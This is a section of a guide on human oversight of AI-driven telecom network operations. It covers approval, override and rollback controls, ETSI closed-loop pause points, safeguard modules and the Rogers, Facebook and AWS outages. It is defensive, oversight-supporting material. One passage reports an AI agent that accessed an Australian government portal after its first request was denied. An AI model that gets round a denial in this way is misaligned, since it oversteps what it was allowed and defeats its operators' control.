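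Deutsche Telekom doesn't state which changes the agent may make without human approval, how many customers a change may affect, or who can stop it. Engineers may well approve the larger changes. The system mainly handles expected congestion, so its record would not be good evidence for letting software restart failing equipment.

O2 Telefónica in Germany describes a more limited role for its Network Operations Agent (NOA). According to RCR Wireless, a trade publication, NOA suggests diagnostic steps and possible solutions based on earlier cases, and answers engineers' questions. The company wants software to process more tickets automatically, but NOA currently advises engineers. Its parent company, Telefónica, counted 12 Level 4 use cases at the end of 2025 and expects to reach Level 3.75 in 2028 and Level 4 in 2030. A figure such as 3.75 presumably averages many processes, so readers can't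 tell from it which processes run without approval.

The Australian operator TPG Telecom uses agents to combine network data with complaints and recommend solutions. According to iTnews, Gaston De Arriba, its general manager of technology operations, said at a Cisco event in Melbourne that the company was moving slowly to keep the agents within defined boundaries. He was also concerned about security and about how quickly the agents could increase operating costs.

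Verizon plans to use Ericsson's radio network controller across the United States. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) reports that one of Verizon's own applications already removes manual work from handovers between radio technologies for fixed wireless customers. Verizon also plans to test applications that detect anomalies and explain their causes.

| Operator | What it has announced | What is public about permissions |
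|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom | RAN Guardian recommends and makes changes | Examples of changes, but no approval rules |
| O2 Telefónica | NOA advises engineers | Advice now, with more automatic ticket handling as a goal |
| TPG Telecom | Agents recommend solutions | "Defined boundaries", without details |
| Verizon | Software runs one handover process without manual work | The process, but not its limits |

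A documented permission would name the action, the equipment it covers, the conditions for using it and the person responsible. Operators may have such documents but keep them private for security reasons. Without access to them, an outsider can't tell whether two companies that both claim autonomy allow their software to do the same things.

Claims about autonomy across the industry can differ without conflicting, because an operator can run one process at Level 4 while engineers still make most decisions elsewhere. TM Forum reported that companies showed Level 4 capabilities in several parts of the network at its June 2025 conference, and that operators were putting autonomous networks into use. Nokia puts most operators between Levels 2 and 3, and NVIDIA's *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI* gives the same range for network operations. NVIDIA, which sells technology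 for AI agents, recommends that people review proposed changes in higher-risk areas before the software makes them.

### The dispute over closed loops

The main argument for closed loops is speed, since software can move traffic within seconds at any hour. Closed loops also apply the same conditions every time and free staff to work on unusual faults. TM Forum expects Level 4 to let operators repair faults within minutes and maintain more devices per employee. These are targets from an association that promotes autonomous networks, but the speed advantage is hard to dispute when a predicted fault is likely to occur before a person can approve the action.

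The software's accuracy is a weaker reason to drop human approval, because accuracy reduces the number of wrong actions but doesn't limit the damage each one can do. A network may also face conditions that didn't occur while the system was being tested, such as a regional power cut that affects both the main and backup paths.

By November 2026, operators and industry bodies were questioning whether they could trust AI agents. TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* connects these doubts to incidents in which agents took unexpected actions. In one case, an agent accessed an Australian government portal after the system denied its first request. Jeremy Legg, chief technology officer at AT&T, warned that agents and other companies' software could create security risks beyond any single network. T-Mobile US said it was investing more in monitoring AI and responding to it.

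Guy Lupo, who leads TM Forum's work on trustworthy AI, told TelecomTV, "You can be at Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted." He argues that operators need to reconstruct which agent took an action, why, and whether it had permission. Logs may not be enough, because they can record a change without the reason for it. In a survey by TM Forum and IBM, 72% of operators believed their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence for this.

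An operator that can't reconstruct past decisions will struggle to judge whether its software should have more authority. But the gap between 72% and 14% doesn't show that the other operators' systems are unsafe. TM Forum also has an interest in drawing attention to the gap, since it launched a certification for trustworthy AI in October 2026.

Few of these people are calling for operators to stop. Terje Jensen, a security executive at Telenor, wants companies to revise their plans as they learn more about the latest models. Telenor is testing the models on its software and reviewing its recovery plans.

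Much of the concern is about agents that choose their own steps, but a closed loop doesn't need such an agent. An operator can let a language model investigate a suspect link and write the explanation, while a short program with fixed limits decides whether to move the traffic. Engineers can read that program and test it on past forecasts before it runs on the live network. This keeps most of the speed of automation, but a person has to handle every case outside the limits.

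## Building approval, override and rollback controls

Once an operator has decided which actions need approval, its engineers need more than an "Approve" button. They may want to see more evidence, delay the start, reorder the steps, or reverse an action that has already begun. A person overrides the system by rejecting, changing, interrupting or reversing what it proposes or does.

### Ten controls for engineers

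The table lists a possible set of controls in roughly the order an engineer would need them. The permissions are a starting point, since a small NOC may have only one person on shift, who would need all of them.

| Control | What the screen must show | Who may use it | What the system records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Forecast, evidence and exact commands | Anyone on shift | Who opened it, and which version |
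| Request data | Available tests, and whether they disturb service | Anyone for readings, tier 2 for disruptive tests | Request and result |
| Accept | Customers at risk, undo plan, expiry time | Engineers authorised for that equipment | Name, time, plan version, conditions |
| Edit | Old and new plans side by side | Tier 2 | Both versions and the reason |
| Schedule | Chance of failure before the chosen time | Same as accept | Chosen time, and who will be on duty |
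| Reject | Expected cost of doing nothing | Same as accept | Reason |
| Quarantine | What the system will stop doing, and to what | Tier 2 | Owner and review date |
| Pause | Current step, and where the system will halt | Anyone on shift | Times of the request and the actual halt |
| Stop | Steps already complete | Anyone on shift | State of the network at the stop |
| Roll back | What it would restore, and what has changed since | Tier 2 or shift lead | States before and after |

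Reading an error counter is harmless, but some tests used to gather data take a link out of service. Zhao and colleagues recommend separate tools for reading, testing and changing the system, so that software with permission to investigate can't also make changes.

Ciena's design, described by Ong and colleagues, lets the engineer review the scripts, change their order, choose a date and time, and press a button to execute them. The start time can default to "immediately", so an engineer who approves a line-card restart in the afternoon and forgets to change the time would interrupt service for everyone on the card. For disruptive actions, leaving the time blank until the engineer picks one would be safer. An edited plan also needs the same safety checks as a new one, because changing the order of two steps can change their effect.

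The reject control needs a "none of these" option, since every action on the list may be wrong. In *SoK*, a review of software that makes decisions for network control, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a decision engine would detect that it had no acceptable choice. The engine requested another option in 45 of 48 such cases on one task, but escalated only 4 of 120 infeasible routes on another. An engineer therefore can't assume that the software will flag a list with no acceptable action.

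Ong and colleagues use "quarantine" to mean setting aside an issue for manual investigation, isolating equipment that behaves abnormally for unknown reasons, or taking a faulty prediction model out of use. The screen has to show which of these the quarantine button does. Setting aside a port's forecast, for example, doesn't move any traffic off the port. Quarantine lets the staff on shift deal with urgent faults while other engineers investigate, but each case needs an owner or it may stay in quarantine indefinitely.

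Pausing a plan allows it to continue later and stopping ends it, but neither reverses changes already made to the network. Stopping halfway can be worse than finishing, for instance if the system has closed the old path but not yet opened the new one. Anyone on shift should still be able to stop an action, because the person who first notices a problem may be junior. Restarting it can require an authorised engineer.

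### Supervising a closed loop under ETSI's specification

Closed loops need these controls too, although nobody approves their individual actions in normal operation. ETSI's *Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM); Closed-Loop Automation* (2021), also known as ZSM 009-1, is meant to reduce direct human intervention. It nevertheless calls for people to be able to set a loop's goals, monitor its performance, and approve or reject its actions. Four of its services are useful to a supervisor:

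| Service | What a supervisor can do |
|---|---|
| Governance | Start or stop a loop and change its goals |
| Information reporting | Check a loop's health and whether it is meeting its goals |
| Execution management | Halt a loop at a set point, change its plan, and let it continue |
| Post-execution coordination | Disable one type of action, or allow it only under a stated condition |

The main tool for human approval is the pause point, a place in the loop where execution can halt. It works like this:

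1. The designer defines a pause point, for example between the decision and execution stages.
2. The supervisor enables it.
3. When the loop gets there, it holds the plan back from the next stage and notifies the supervisor.
4. The supervisor can change the plan, let the loop continue or stop it.
5. If the supervisor has set a time limit and nobody answers, the loop continues or stops, depending on an earlier setting.

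An operator can create an approval gate by permanently enabling the pause point before execution. A pause point after the analysis stage is too early, because the engineer would see a diagnosis but not yet a plan.

Pause points are less useful in an emergency. ETSI makes the ability to pause a loop on request optional, and a loop that has it still runs until the next pause point. If the only pause point comes before a 20-step plan, an engineer who spots a problem at step 3 can't use it to prevent step 4. A pause also halts only one flow within one loop, so another loop may keep changing the same equipment unless the supervisor disables the action there as well.

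The specification doesn't guarantee that everyone who needs these services can use them. Each part of the network that runs closed loops must have a governance service, but it doesn't have to make that service available outside that part. A central NOC might therefore be unable to stop a loop in the radio network. Suppliers can also sell ready-made loops whose internal stages the operator can't see. Before buying one, an operator should ask for a list of its pause points and test each of them.

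### Ciena's approval triggers and safeguard

The software in Ciena's patent requests human confirmation only in certain cases. Ong and colleagues list three: when the decision is ambiguous, when the action could affect mission-critical services, and when the action has legal implications.

The patent explains only the first trigger in detail. The safeguard software can require one diagnosis to be clearly more probable than the others, or its probability to exceed a high threshold. If the probabilities were 48% for a dirty connector and 45% for a damaged one, the software would refer the case to an engineer. At 90% and 10%, it probably wouldn't, even if the model was overconfident. The other two triggers depend on information that telemetry doesn't contain, such as which circuit serves a hospital or carries emergency calls. Someone has to keep a list of these circuits up to date, because the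 software won't refer a case to an engineer if the circuit is missing from the list.

Human confirmation is also an optional feature in the patent, so a product based on it might not include the triggers.

The safeguard module sits between the AI system and the controller that changes the network, and it can allow, block or modify each action. Ong and colleagues want it because AI models can be very accurate on average and still make rare, extreme errors. In their example, a neural network estimated a property of optical fibre to within 0.2 decibels more than 99.9% of the time, but a few of its errors were enormous.

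The module compares the AI system's answer with one from a conservative method based on fixed engineering rules. The conservative answer is less precise, but its error has a known limit:

| AI estimate | Conservative estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 ± 0.1 dB (11.9 to 12.1) | 15 ± 4 dB (11 to 19) | 12 dB passes |
| 4 ± 0.1 dB (3.9 to 4.1) | 15 ± 4 dB (11 to 19) | The module blocks the result |

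The module accepts the AI estimate of 12 dB and keeps its precision because the estimate is inside the conservative range. The estimate of 4 dB is well outside that range.

This check limits the size of an error but doesn't show that an estimate is right. If the true value were 12 dB, an AI estimate of 18 dB would also pass, although 6 dB is a fourfold difference in power. The check could also block a correct estimate if the engineering rules didn't fit an unusual piece of equipment. Both methods can be wrong at once if they use the same faulty sensor. The patent suggests independent data collectors as a defence against attackers who feed in fake data, and these could also help when a shared sensor is faulty.

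Ong and colleagues accept that the safeguard will sometimes block good actions and make the network less efficient in order to avoid disasters. They report no trial of how often either happens. The module has a passthrough mode that disables it, so an operator should restrict who can turn that mode on and show everyone on shift when the mode is active.

### A rerouting request from preview to rollback

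In the earlier example of authority limits, software could move traffic off a suspect link by itself only if the backup would be no more than 70% full afterwards. Suppose a link carrying 30 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) will probably fail overnight. Its backup can carry 100 Gbit/s and already carries 44, so the move would fill it to 74%. The system has to ask an engineer, who may approve up to 80%. The evening might then go as follows, with invented figures:

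| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 17:00 | Preview | The system shows the commands, the 74% load, the customers on both paths and the undo plan |
| 17:06 | Approval | The engineer approves the move on condition that the backup stays below 80% |
| 17:10 | Recheck | The backup now carries 52 Gbit/s, so the move would fill it to 82%, and the system halts |
| 17:12 | New approval | The engineer approves a smaller move of 20 Gbit/s |
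| 17:13 | Second recheck | The backup carries 54 Gbit/s, so the load would reach 74%, and the move can start |
| 17:13 | Limited execution | The system moves the first 4 Gbit/s and waits |
| 17:18 | Health check | Packet loss on the backup has risen from 0.01% to 0.4%, above the limit of 0.1% |
| 17:19 | Rollback | The system confirms that the original link still works and returns the 4 Gbit/s |
| 17:22 | Final check | Packet loss is back to 0.01%, and the ticket stays open |

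The preview should list the actual commands, because it is the engineer's only chance to find a mistake before it affects anyone. A summary such as "move traffic to backup" could be correct even if the commands name the wrong link.

The recheck uses new readings. Without it, the system would have filled the backup to 82%, a load the engineer had ruled out. Ong and colleagues' safeguard can similarly compare the network's current state with a decision the AI system based on an earlier state.

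The health check has to measure the service itself. At 17:13 the routers would have confirmed the new settings, but Li and colleagues distinguish an acknowledgement from a verified outcome. The routers applied the settings correctly, yet customers still lost packets, perhaps because the backup had a faulty port that nobody had noticed while it carried less traffic. Moving a fifth of the traffic first kept the damage small.

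Packet loss might also have risen for an unrelated reason. ETSI describes an impact assessment to detect unwanted results, determine whether the action caused them, and choose how to undo the damage. This assessment is particularly hard when several loops have acted at once, and ETSI left most of the necessary functions to later work. In this example, the return to 0.01% after the rollback is fairly good evidence that the move caused the rise.

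The rollback returned the traffic to a link that will probably fail overnight. The engineer now has to find another path or send a technician, and has lost 22 minutes of the lead time.

### Stale approvals and missing answers

An approval becomes stale when the conditions behind it no longer hold. In the example, the backup had six percentage points to spare at 17:00, and its load was rising by 0.8 points a minute:

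6 / 0.8 = 7.5 minutes

The approval at 17:06 was therefore good for only another minute and a half. An expiry time helps, but the load could jump at any moment, so the system should also check the conditions immediately before acting.

Other changes should cancel an approval, such as an edit to the plan, a lower probability of failure, or the start of maintenance on the backup. A night-time job may also need confirmation from whoever is on duty when it runs, since the engineer who approved it in the afternoon will have gone home. Approval to clean a connector can last for days, because little is likely to change.

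The system also needs a rule for when nobody responds to an approval request. ETSI lets the supervisor choose in advance whether the loop continues or stops at the time limit. If it continues, the approval gate only gives the supervisor time to veto the action, much like level 6 on the automation scale by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens.

If nobody answers an approval request, the system should stop by default. If an action is safe enough to go ahead without an answer, the operator could usually have let the system take it alone from the start. Continuing makes sense in fewer cases, when the action has passed the tests for acting alone but the engineer may have information the software lacks, such as a technician's unplanned visit. The system should try a second person before the time limit. If neither person answers, it should record "no answer" as a separate result so that nobody later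 mistakes silence for approval.

Approval requests are most likely to go unanswered when many arrive together. Suppose a storm produces ten requests at once, each approval takes five minutes, and requests expire after 15 minutes. A single engineer can decide three in time, and the other seven expire. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a software decision process handled every request within ten seconds when requests came one at a time, but none when about five arrived each second and had to queue. An operator should therefore test its approval process with a realistic burst of requests and handle those with the shortest lead time first.

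### Limits of rollback

A rollback returns the network to an earlier known state, but it can't reverse everything that happened in between:

| Action | What a rollback can restore | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Move traffic | The earlier route | Calls that dropped during the move |
| Restart a line card | The card's settings | The lost service, fault evidence in the card's memory, or a card that won't start again |
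| Upgrade a device's software | Usually the old version | Data that the old version can no longer read |
| Delete a configuration | The last saved copy | Changes made since that copy |

Some changes also cut the connection that engineers use to manage the device, so the undo command never arrives.

STRATUS, the experimental cloud system that can undo its own changes, has a "transactional no-regression" property, which *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) compares to a rollback mechanism. "Transactional" means that the software either completes or reverses a group of changes as a whole, and "no-regression" means that the service should end up no worse than it began. The property depends on a working undo function and on nobody else making changes at the same time.

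A rollback can easily fail to work as expected in a network. For example, a router may accept its old settings but still need several minutes to relearn its routes. A five-step plan needs a working rollback for each step, usually run in reverse order. If each rollback works 99% of the time and failures are independent, all five work about 95% of the time. A recent test on the same type of equipment is better evidence that a rollback will work than the presence of a command labelled "undo".

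The assumption that nobody else is making changes is harder to guarantee. Suppose routers prefer the link with the lowest cost setting, and the following happens:

1. At 14:00, the software raises a link's cost from 10 to 100 to move traffic away.
2. At 14:03, an engineer who plans to disconnect the link raises the cost to 500.
3. At 14:05, the software's health check fails, and its rollback restores the value of 10.

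Traffic returns to the link just before the engineer disconnects it. The rollback worked as designed, but it overwrote someone else's change. To prevent this, the software can lock the setting while it works. It can also check before rolling back that the value is still the 100 it wrote, and ask an engineer if it isn't. The lock has to apply to other closed loops as well as people. ETSI's specification gives each loop a priority that can determine which loop acts first on shared equipment, but this doesn't protect an engineer's manual change.

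*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* found that evidence for this kind of rollback and similar practices came mainly from code repositories and test systems. STRATUS is more useful to a network operator as a list of conditions to check than as proof that automatic rollback is safe.

### Decision records

A log of commands would show that traffic moved at 17:13 and returned at 17:19, but not that the engineer had set an 80% limit or that the system halted once because of it. ETSI requires closed loops to log their actions and recommends letting operators choose how long to keep the logs. It recommends, but does not require, monitoring that would support an audit of decisions based on AI. An operator that wants to know why its software acted therefore has to ask for more than ETSI requires.

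Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026), in *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks*, describe four ways an automated change can go wrong while the service appears healthy. They propose deciding for each service what the system must check and record, and keeping the information needed for recovery. Each of their four problems suggests something to put in the record:

| Problem | What the record needs |
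|---|---|
| The system acts on old information | Time of each reading it used |
| It repeats an action | A unique number for each request |
| It applies only part of a change | Steps planned and steps completed |
| It enters a fallback mode that relaxes its rules | Rules and limits in force at the time |

The unique number can also prevent a repeated restart. If a restart command gets no reply, the software may send it again, and a device that recognises the number can ignore the duplicate.

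The record should include a copy of what the engineer saw, because the forecast may have changed by the time anyone reviews the decision. An approval that looks careless next to the final readings may have been sensible when the engineer gave it. The record should also include the engineer's reason for any override, preferably chosen from a short list with space for a comment, because a long form would encourage people to accept the recommendation just to avoid filling it in.

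### Learning from overrides

Ciena's software uses engineers' decisions to improve its recommendations. Ong and colleagues collect explicit feedback, such as a corrected cause or an edited repair procedure, and implicit feedback, which the software infers from what people do. For example, the software treats moving equipment into or out of quarantine as feedback on the prediction.

Engineers can override the same recommendation for different reasons. An engineer might reject a connector cleaning because the connector is clean, because a different repair would work better, or because no technician is available. Only the first reason is evidence against the diagnosis. If the software treats all three as errors, it will learn to stop reporting real faults when crews are busy. Edits to the repair procedures also carry a risk, because one engineer's workaround for an unusual site could become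 the standard advice everywhere. In the patent's design, experienced staff manage the procedures, and the system keeps earlier versions so they can reverse a bad edit.

The patent also treats pressing "execute" as implicit feedback. The software can use it to evaluate its recommendations, then carry out the steps without a human trigger once the measured accuracy and false-positive rate are good enough. But an engineer who presses the button may have checked the recommendation thoroughly or not at all.

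Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 650 are right, and the operator removes the approval gate once measured accuracy reaches 95%. Engineers accept all the correct recommendations, so the result depends on how many of the 350 wrong ones they catch:

| | Engineers catch 40 | Engineers catch 175 |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 11% | 50% |
| Recommendations accepted | 960 | 825 |
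| Accuracy measured by acceptance | 96% | 82.5% |
| True accuracy | 65% | 65% |
| Approval gate | Removed | Kept |

The software is equally accurate in both cases. The approval gate is removed where engineers check least, because every mistake they miss counts as a success. Adding a false-positive rate doesn't help if it is calculated from the same clicks, and the patent doesn't explain how to measure it independently.

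Two other parts of the design could strengthen this effect. When an engineer selects a repair, the software can update the "predictability factor" on the display, so one person's unchecked acceptance may make the next person more confident. Ong and colleagues also suggest that measured accuracy could support flexible pricing. A supplier that earned more for a higher accuracy score would have a financial reason to make accepting a repair easier than rejecting it.

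Sprecher (2021), in *The recently released ETSI ZSM specification on closed-loop enablers*, expects closed loops to need less human supervision as they operate safely and trust grows. That is reasonable if the trust comes from verified results, but operators can also frequently accept a loop's decisions out of habit or lack of time.

An operator can avoid the problem by measuring accuracy from what happened after the action. For a connector cleaning, the technician records whether the connector was dirty and whether the readings improved. For a traffic move, the health check provides some of the evidence. Recommendations without a clear result count as unknown. By this measure, the software in the example would score about 65% however often engineers pressed the button, so the gate would stay. The operator also needs a separate test of the catch rate. A named person should decide whether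 to remove the gate, one type of action at a time.

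## Keeping manual control when automation or the network fails

An override button is useless if its command has to travel over the failed network. A separate cable to the equipment doesn't help much if the engineer's login, address lookup or phone still depends on that network.

*Is it really always the DNS?* (2025), an article from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, compares restarting online services with restarting a power grid. A large generator needs electricity for its controls and magnets before it can produce any, so something like a small petrol generator has to start it. Online services likewise need engineers who can intervene by hand and an earlier state that those engineers know works.

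Rogers, Facebook and Amazon Web Services (AWS) have each had a major outage in which engineers lost some of their usual means of recovery. Fault-prediction models didn't cause these outages, so the outages are evidence about automated checks and manual recovery in general, and the lessons for fault prediction are inferences.

### How operators lose the skill to intervene

Manual control requires an operator who knows what to do, as well as a working connection. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation makes operators less likely to have this knowledge. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails. But people forget knowledge they don't use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored the system for years may have lost the skills needed to take over. Taking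 over also requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

Suppose ten NOC engineers together reroute traffic by hand 500 times a year, or 50 times each. If software takes over 98% of these cases, each engineer is left with one a year, probably one the software couldn't handle.

Bainbridge also pointed out that operators of manually controlled plants often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer who suddenly has to take over from software has no such preparation. Early automated plants could rely on staff who had once run them by hand, but later staff would lack that experience.

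Her paper is an argument based on earlier research into industrial plants and aircraft, and contains no data on network staff. Her points about physical skills, such as the timing of a control movement, matter less in a NOC. Her argument about diagnosis probably applies, because engineers learn which explanations to trust by testing them on real faults.

One of her remedies was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. In the example above, reserving one in ten of the automated cases for manual handling would give each engineer about five more a year. The reserved cases should have plenty of lead time. For rare faults, she recommended simulator training in general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, since their operators get the least practice.

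### Rogers, July 2022

Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) is an independent review for the CRTC, Canada's telecommunications regulator. It relies mainly on Rogers's own answers, and the published version omits many technical details.

At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, Rogers staff began deleting a filter from the company's distribution routers, which pass traffic to the core of the network. The filter had limited how much routing information reached the core. Without it, the core routers received more than they could process, and by 4:58 they had stopped carrying traffic. More than 12 million customers lost service, and Rogers took about 26 hours to restore it fully. Many customers couldn't call 911 because Rogers' radio network was still working, which kept their phones from switching to another company's network.

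The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers rated the first change as high risk and later ones as medium. Its risk algorithm took earlier successes into account and rated the change that caused the outage as low risk. Staff therefore didn't have to test the change in a laboratory, examine it more closely or get approval from higher up. Xona Partners found that this went against industry practice, which is to treat such routing changes as high risk however well the previous ones went.

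Five successful phases are weak evidence that the next will be safe, even if all the changes are alike. If each phase had a one in ten chance of causing an outage, all five would still succeed 59% of the time. The changes at Rogers were not alike, so the earlier successes were even weaker evidence that the sixth phase would be safe. Similarly, a hundred successful traffic moves by forecasting software are not evidence that it can safely restart a line card.

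Recovery was slow because the management network, which engineers use to reach the equipment, ran over the core that had failed. The NOC had no backup connection from another company. Most staff also relied on Rogers phones, and Rogers took nearly five hours to send other operators' SIM cards to remote sites. Engineers couldn't read the failed routers' error logs at first. Rogers had made several changes that night, and the incident team suspected two of them. The engineers concentrated on the core routers, although the fault came from the distribution routers, and took about 14 hours to find the cause.

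Rogers has since built a separate management network, bought backup connections from other companies and replaced the risk algorithm. Xona Partners believes the new algorithm would have rated the change as high risk, but describes the algorithm as complex and unproven. The regulator accepted in CRTC's *Telecom* (2024), a letter to Rogers, that the company had addressed the cause of the outage. In a July 2026 filing listed in CRTC's *General Information*, Rogers repeated that it had implemented everything Xona Partners recommended.

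### Facebook, October 2021

The only detailed account of Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 is the company's own, *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* (Facebook, 2021). Facebook explained that a command issued during routine maintenance to assess the capacity of its backbone, the network connecting its data centres, instead disconnected the whole backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. When Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked about the tool, the company declined to add anything, so outsiders can't tell what kind of second check would have caught the mistake.

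An automatic rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, stop announcing themselves to the internet if they can't reach the data centres. This is sensible when one site has a bad connection, because other sites can answer instead. With the backbone down, every site stopped announcing its servers at once, so the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook. The loss of DNS also broke many of the tools engineers used to investigate outages.

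Facebook's engineers lost both their normal remote access and their out-of-band access, a separate route for managing equipment when the main network is down. Facebook doesn't explain why the second route failed. It sent staff to the data centres, where security measures against intruders delayed them. Facebook considers the extra security worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

Its "storm" drills, in which staff take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, had taught engineers how to restore load gradually. This helped with the restart, because power use had dropped by tens of megawatts at individual data centres and a sudden return of traffic could have caused new failures. But the drills had never simulated the loss of the whole backbone, so they had not tested whether engineers could reach the equipment without it.

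### AWS, October 2025

The AWS outage began inside software that was supposed to keep a service available. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* covers the events of 19 and 20 October 2025 in its Northern Virginia region. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. One program regularly writes a plan listing the addresses where customers can reach it, and three copies of another program, called DNS Enactors, put the plans into effect. They collided as follows:

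1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one, then ran into unusual delays.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan.
3. The delayed Enactor, still relying on its earlier check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up process deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the database in that region.

The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand:

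| Time (Pacific) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The database's addresses disappeared |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers traced the outage to DNS |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes restored important internal tools |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restored the addresses |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers began restarting the system that manages physical servers |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers turned off automatic failover for load balancers |
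| 2:09 p.m. | Engineers turned it back on |
| 2:20 p.m. | The disruption ended |

Craig Howard, an AWS engineer, later gave a talk that Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) describes as more detailed than the written summary. According to an automatic transcript Kazuya posted in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, many of the recovery tools needed a working Enactor, the component that had failed. One alarm pointed directly to the cause, but it was lost among hundreds of others. The DNS records had long machine-generated names that were hard for tired engineers to tell apart.

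The outage continued after the database was restored. The system that manages physical servers tried to re-establish contact with all of them, and so many requests piled up that they expired before it could complete them. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several fixes before limiting new work and restarting selected machines.

Later that morning, new servers went into service before their network settings had arrived. They failed their health checks, and the automation took working load-balancer capacity out of service. Turning off automatic failover restored that capacity. Forecasting software could do similar damage if delayed telemetry made healthy links appear to be about to fail.

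AWS also switched off the DNS automation worldwide, because the same collision could have happened in any region. Howard said the existing addresses stayed in place, but AWS couldn't necessarily add capacity while the automation was off. It was running again everywhere by 28 October.

AWS engineers found the first cause in 50 minutes, compared with about 14 hours at Rogers. Better access to their systems may have helped the AWS engineers, but the two faults were too different to tell how much.

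### Six checks and how to test them

Xona Partners recommends separate management networks, audits involving several teams, laboratory tests, fewer simultaneous changes and realistic drills. The AWS and Facebook accounts mostly describe what was missing. The tests below are inferences from the three cases, adapted to software that acts on forecasts:

| Check | How to test it | What failure looks like |
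|---|---|---|
| Separate management path | Disconnect the NOC from the main network and log in to a remote test router | The login, address lookup or phone system stops working |
| Independent validation | Submit known dangerous commands in a laboratory, then repeat with the validator switched off | A dangerous command gets through in either test |
| Off switch for automation | Stop automatic actions in one area at a quiet time | Forecasts or alarms also stop, or waiting actions still run |
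| Current manual procedures | Ask an engineer who didn't write the procedure to follow it with the automation off | A step needs the automation, the author's help or a device that no longer exists |
| Staged changes | Make the health check fail deliberately after the first stage | The second stage starts anyway |
| Drills | Plant a fault in a test network and take away the usual tools | Staff can't contact each other, find the fault or fix it in the target time |

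A backup management connection from another company may share a cable duct or power supply with the main one, so the operator has to check the physical route as well as the contract. Manual control may also depend on cloud services. During the AWS outage, some customers couldn't sign in to their control screens, and customers couldn't open support cases. An operator that runs its forecasting software in the cloud should repeat the test with the cloud login blocked. Emergency passwords need to be available offline, with strict limits on who can use them.

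Two validators that use the same code or data can make the same mistake. A limit built into the equipment is a stronger safeguard because it applies whatever people or software have approved. Xona Partners found that a cap on how much routing data the core routers accepted could have prevented the Rogers outage, even though the network change had the wrong risk rating.

Zhao and colleagues recommend separate tools for reading and changing the network, which make this off-switch test easier to pass. Engineers also need to know how much the automation has been compensating for. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing failure by correcting its effects. For example, if software has been moving traffic away from one weak link after another, the network may look healthy until the last spare path is full. The display should show how many links the software is avoiding.

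Every software update can make a manual procedure out of date, so updates are a natural time to test it again. Bainbridge thought written procedures alone were not enough for operators to handle unfamiliar events, so some exercises should include a fault that the procedures don't cover.

**Staged changes.** The first stage of a risky change should take place in a laboratory or an isolated part of the network, so that damage can't spread. The Rogers change began on a single distribution router, and within 15 minutes the whole core had failed. Routers can also restore their old settings automatically if an engineer loses access before confirming a change. Rogers had not set this up, and Xona Partners couldn't determine whether it would have helped on the distribution routers.

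Rogers held drills before its outage, but they didn't reveal that staff lacked backup phones or that the NOC lacked a backup connection. After the outage, the company ran tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imaginary incident. Xona Partners recommended going further than these exercises. A participant can say "I'd call the site" without discovering that the phone is dead. Every shift should take part in drills, since a drill that always involves the same two experts doesn't test the night staff.

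### Is manual control too slow?

People are often slow in an emergency, and they make mistakes. Rogers staff caused the outage by deleting the filter, then took 14 hours to find out why the network had failed. Bainbridge accepted that people are less effective under time pressure. She argued that failures developing within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

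An operator can switch off the software that chooses repairs and still keep a few automatic emergency actions with fixed limits. For example, a router can enforce a cap on routing data without a forecast or a remote connection. AWS is also adding a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Such actions can contain the damage while engineers work out what is wrong.

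Limits on automatic actions have to cover their combined effect. Each Facebook site followed a reasonable rule, but the sites all withdrew together. If a region has 20 equal links and a faulty update makes 12 of them look about to fail, software without a limit could remove all 12 and leave 40% of the capacity. If the software were allowed to remove only two without approval, 90% would remain. Sites that have lost contact with each other can't count the total removed, so each must be given its share of the limit in advance.

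A limit of two links also means that if all 12 really are failing, the software leaves ten in use until an engineer steps in. The engineer needs a working management path to do that.

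## Checking the legal duties of oversight

Approval gates and stop buttons are sensible engineering, and some operators in the European Union may also be legally required to provide them. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets detailed human oversight requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Most fault-prediction software probably falls outside that class, but telecom law applies whether or not a network uses AI.

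### How the AI Act classifies fault prediction

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A neural network that forecasts link failures fits this definition, but a script that raises an alert when received power drops below a limit set by an engineer does not, because a person wrote the whole rule. Software like CableMon, which learned its thresholds from customers' complaints, is harder to classify.

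An AI system must also have a high-risk use listed in Annex III of the Act. One such use is as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, stresses that software must meet all the conditions to fall into this category.

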